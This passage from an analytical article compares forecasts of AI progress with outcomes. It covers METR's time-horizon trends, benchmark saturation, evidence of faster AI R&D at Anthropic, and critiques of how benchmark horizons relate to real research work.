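The faster trend was close each time, and by April 2026 the slower one was too low by almost a factor of five. But METR's estimate for GPT-5 on its old task suite was 2 hours 17 minutes, almost exactly the halfway forecast, so the change of suite decided which forecast looked best at eight months. At 14 and 16 months, the faster trend was more accurate by a wide enough margin that the new suite is unlikely to be the whole reason.

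Both forecasts are exponential, so an analyst who had correctly chosen that form could still have been wrong by a factor of five. Accuracy depended on whether the analyst fitted the whole record or only the last year or so. The simplicity rule favoured the whole record, because one line explained at least 96% of the variation and a break in the trend needed extra parameters.

The choice between exponential and superexponential growth mattered much less. For April 2026, the AI 2027 curve gave an 80% horizon of 1.9 hours, against 1.6 hours for an exponential with the same start. AI models in fact reached three hours that month, according to Todd, and most of the panel had not expected that until the end of the year. The superexponential curve was closer, but both missed by much more than the gap between them. (The full forecast also included a speed-up from AI-assisted research.)

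### How the task suite filled up

A benchmark saturates when the best AI models can do nearly everything in it. On an ordinary benchmark, the scores then bunch together near the top. Lee's example is MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. A curve fitted to MMLU alone would therefore level off even though the models were still improving.

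A time horizon on METR's suite has no maximum score, but the upper limit of the estimate becomes very uncertain. Suppose a suite has three 30-hour tasks and the success curve has a slope of 1. An AI model with a 12-hour horizon would solve each task with a probability of 29%, and one with a 66-hour horizon would do so with a probability of 69%. Solving two of the three is 2.5 times as probable under the 66-hour horizon, while solving only one is 2.2 times as probable under the 12-hour horizon. Shorter tasks hardly help to tell the two horizons apart, because both models would solve most of them.

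METR's measurements became too imprecise to distinguish the candidate curves just as time horizons approached the lengths where those curves differ. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20. The interval of 5 to 66 hours covers 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at METR's recent rate. It excludes the 2.8 hours predicted by the 207-day trend, but it is too wide to distinguish the faster exponential from a superexponential curve or from a sigmoid that levels off at 20 hours.

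METR could restore the precision by adding longer tasks, but paying people to attempt them is expensive. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take several weeks off to do it. METR's November update did add longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues have an appendix on estimating task difficulty and timing people.

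### AI models the public has not seen

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw benchmark scores for unreleased AI models, which most forecasters lack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

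The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate depends on which AI models the analyst includes and whether the fitted trend is allowed to jump.

| Analysis | New slope as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published figure for Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased AI models | 1.7 |
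| METR, with those AI models | 1.9 |
| METR, with AI models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos and no Sonnet models | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the slope changing 10 weeks after an early Mythos | 1.69 |
| METR, across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference between the first two rows to the unreleased AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the 1.4 and the final range.

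The unreleased AI models matter because they are the most recent in the record. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. An analyst who sees only released models can fit the data with a single jump when Mythos arrived and the same slope before and after. That curve fits poorly once the unreleased models are included. However, they add less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased points share dates with public models and took them to be other versions of the same systems.

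dprkay also drew a line through Anthropic's smaller AI models alone, without Mythos, and got a slope of 34.8 points a year. The Mythos line rises by 27 to 29. Both cannot continue for long, since the smaller AI models would soon overtake the larger ones, so at least one of these well-fitting lines has to bend.

The cause of the faster slope in METR's study is also disputed. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Soon after the report, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of frontier progress roughly doubled in 2024, but almost entirely because of OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no such break. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling in pace, and Anthropic's might be the gain from large-scale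 reasoning training, arriving a year late.

In METR's account, better AI models could speed up research again, and the trend could keep bending upwards. In nostalgebraist's account, the trend has moved to a steeper straight line and may stay there. Both accounts fit the same points, but two other figures somewhat favour nostalgebraist's. One is the 1.4 for all developers, because a baseline that includes OpenAI already contains part of the 2024 speed-up. The other is Anthropic's, because METR suggests that the company's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its AI models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

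The second comes from OpenAI, whose internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the comparison in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If AI-assisted research had doubled the pace everywhere, we would expect a larger rise at a company whose researchers also use AI heavily. However, the two indexes differ in detail, and OpenAI may be at an earlier stage.

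Outsiders cannot settle this from METR's report, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR's staff also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

### Horizons on real work

Naam objects to METR's horizons themselves, arguing that forecasts built on them greatly overestimate what AI models can do in real research. Using data the companies published, he estimates that the 80% horizon on internal tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from capability indexes are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

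A constant ratio between the benchmark and real work would not change the shape of the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's recent rate real work would stay about 22 months behind the benchmark. Some of the gap also arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task. Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast, and a tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of about three.

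Naam's more serious claim is that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two bands of task length, which allow a rough check of this claim. The table uses METR's logistic curve, drawn through the two rates in each month, and treats every task in a band as having the band's geometric midpoint length (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

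| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon comes out at 16 minutes, the same as Naam's figure, and it grew slowly, as he says. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's 4.3 months. Naam's conclusion that real work is falling further behind holds at 80% success but hardly at all at 50%. The two horizons grew at different rates because the success curve became shallower, with its slope falling from 1.0 to 0.66. AI models improved a great deal on long tasks but still failed a fair share of short ones.

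The 80% result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If success on the longer band in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely move. The 80% horizon lies far below both bands, so it is itself an extrapolation.

Differences between kinds of work probably explain part of the shallow curve. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run AI models for users. Even the short tasks in such a mixture include many failures, for the same reason that unusually hard tasks lowered Moss's marginal horizon. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the figures understate the growth.

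Google has published data for only one period, so the evidence on growth comes from a single company over a few months. Naam's criticism is still a strong reason not to convert a benchmark horizon directly into a date for automating research.

### Forecast distance and the choice of rule

For forecasts of up to a year, the rule for choosing a curve made little difference. The median crowd forecast did well on four of the five survey benchmarks and did worst where some forecasters ignored the trend. Exponential and superexponential curves for the horizon were still close together. Analysts would have gained more by checking the starting figure and the limits of the test.

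After 14 to 16 months, an exponential fitted to recent data had predicted time horizons best. The simplest curve fitted to the whole record did much worse, and the Wharton sigmoid failed within weeks of publication. Testing predictions on held-out data might have favoured the faster trend, but in early 2025 METR had only seven AI models from 2024 onward to test it on, and Epoch AI's favourable result for accelerating curves came after the speed-up had happened. Forecasts based on the causes of progress have a mixed record. Todd expected four drivers of progress, including reinforcement learning, to keep working until 2028, and so far they have. In late 2025, Kokotajlo expected growth to slow towards its old rate, but it did not.

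Averaging the slow and fast trends gave the second most accurate forecast for Opus 4.6. That forecast was 5.5 hours, which was closer than the slow trend but less than half of METR's estimate of about 12 hours. Reporting both trends as a range would have given 2.8 to 10.7 hours, and even the top of that range is slightly too low. Todd gave intervals with his LEAP forecasts, and three of the five results fell inside them. In the other two cases, he forecast slower progress than actually occurred.

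Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Leaders see unreleased AI models months before anyone else, so their advantage may come from better information. Also, people who always predict rapid progress will look skilled when progress speeds up.

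Experts did far worse on one long-range question. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of AI doing so by the end of 2027 at 7%.

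These results are not enough to rank the rules in general. Nearly all the forecasts cover the same two years and the same speed-up, so one surprise could have caused most of the misses. Had growth returned to its long-run rate in 2025, the forecast from the recent trend would have been almost four times too high by February 2026, and the simplicity rule would have looked best.

There is no useful sample for judging forecasts of three years or more. METR published its trend in March 2025, and the curves that diverge most clearly, such as Moss's, date from 2026. The longest test of a published time-horizon extrapolation so far covers little more than a year, because METR stopped adding points to its plot in May 2026.
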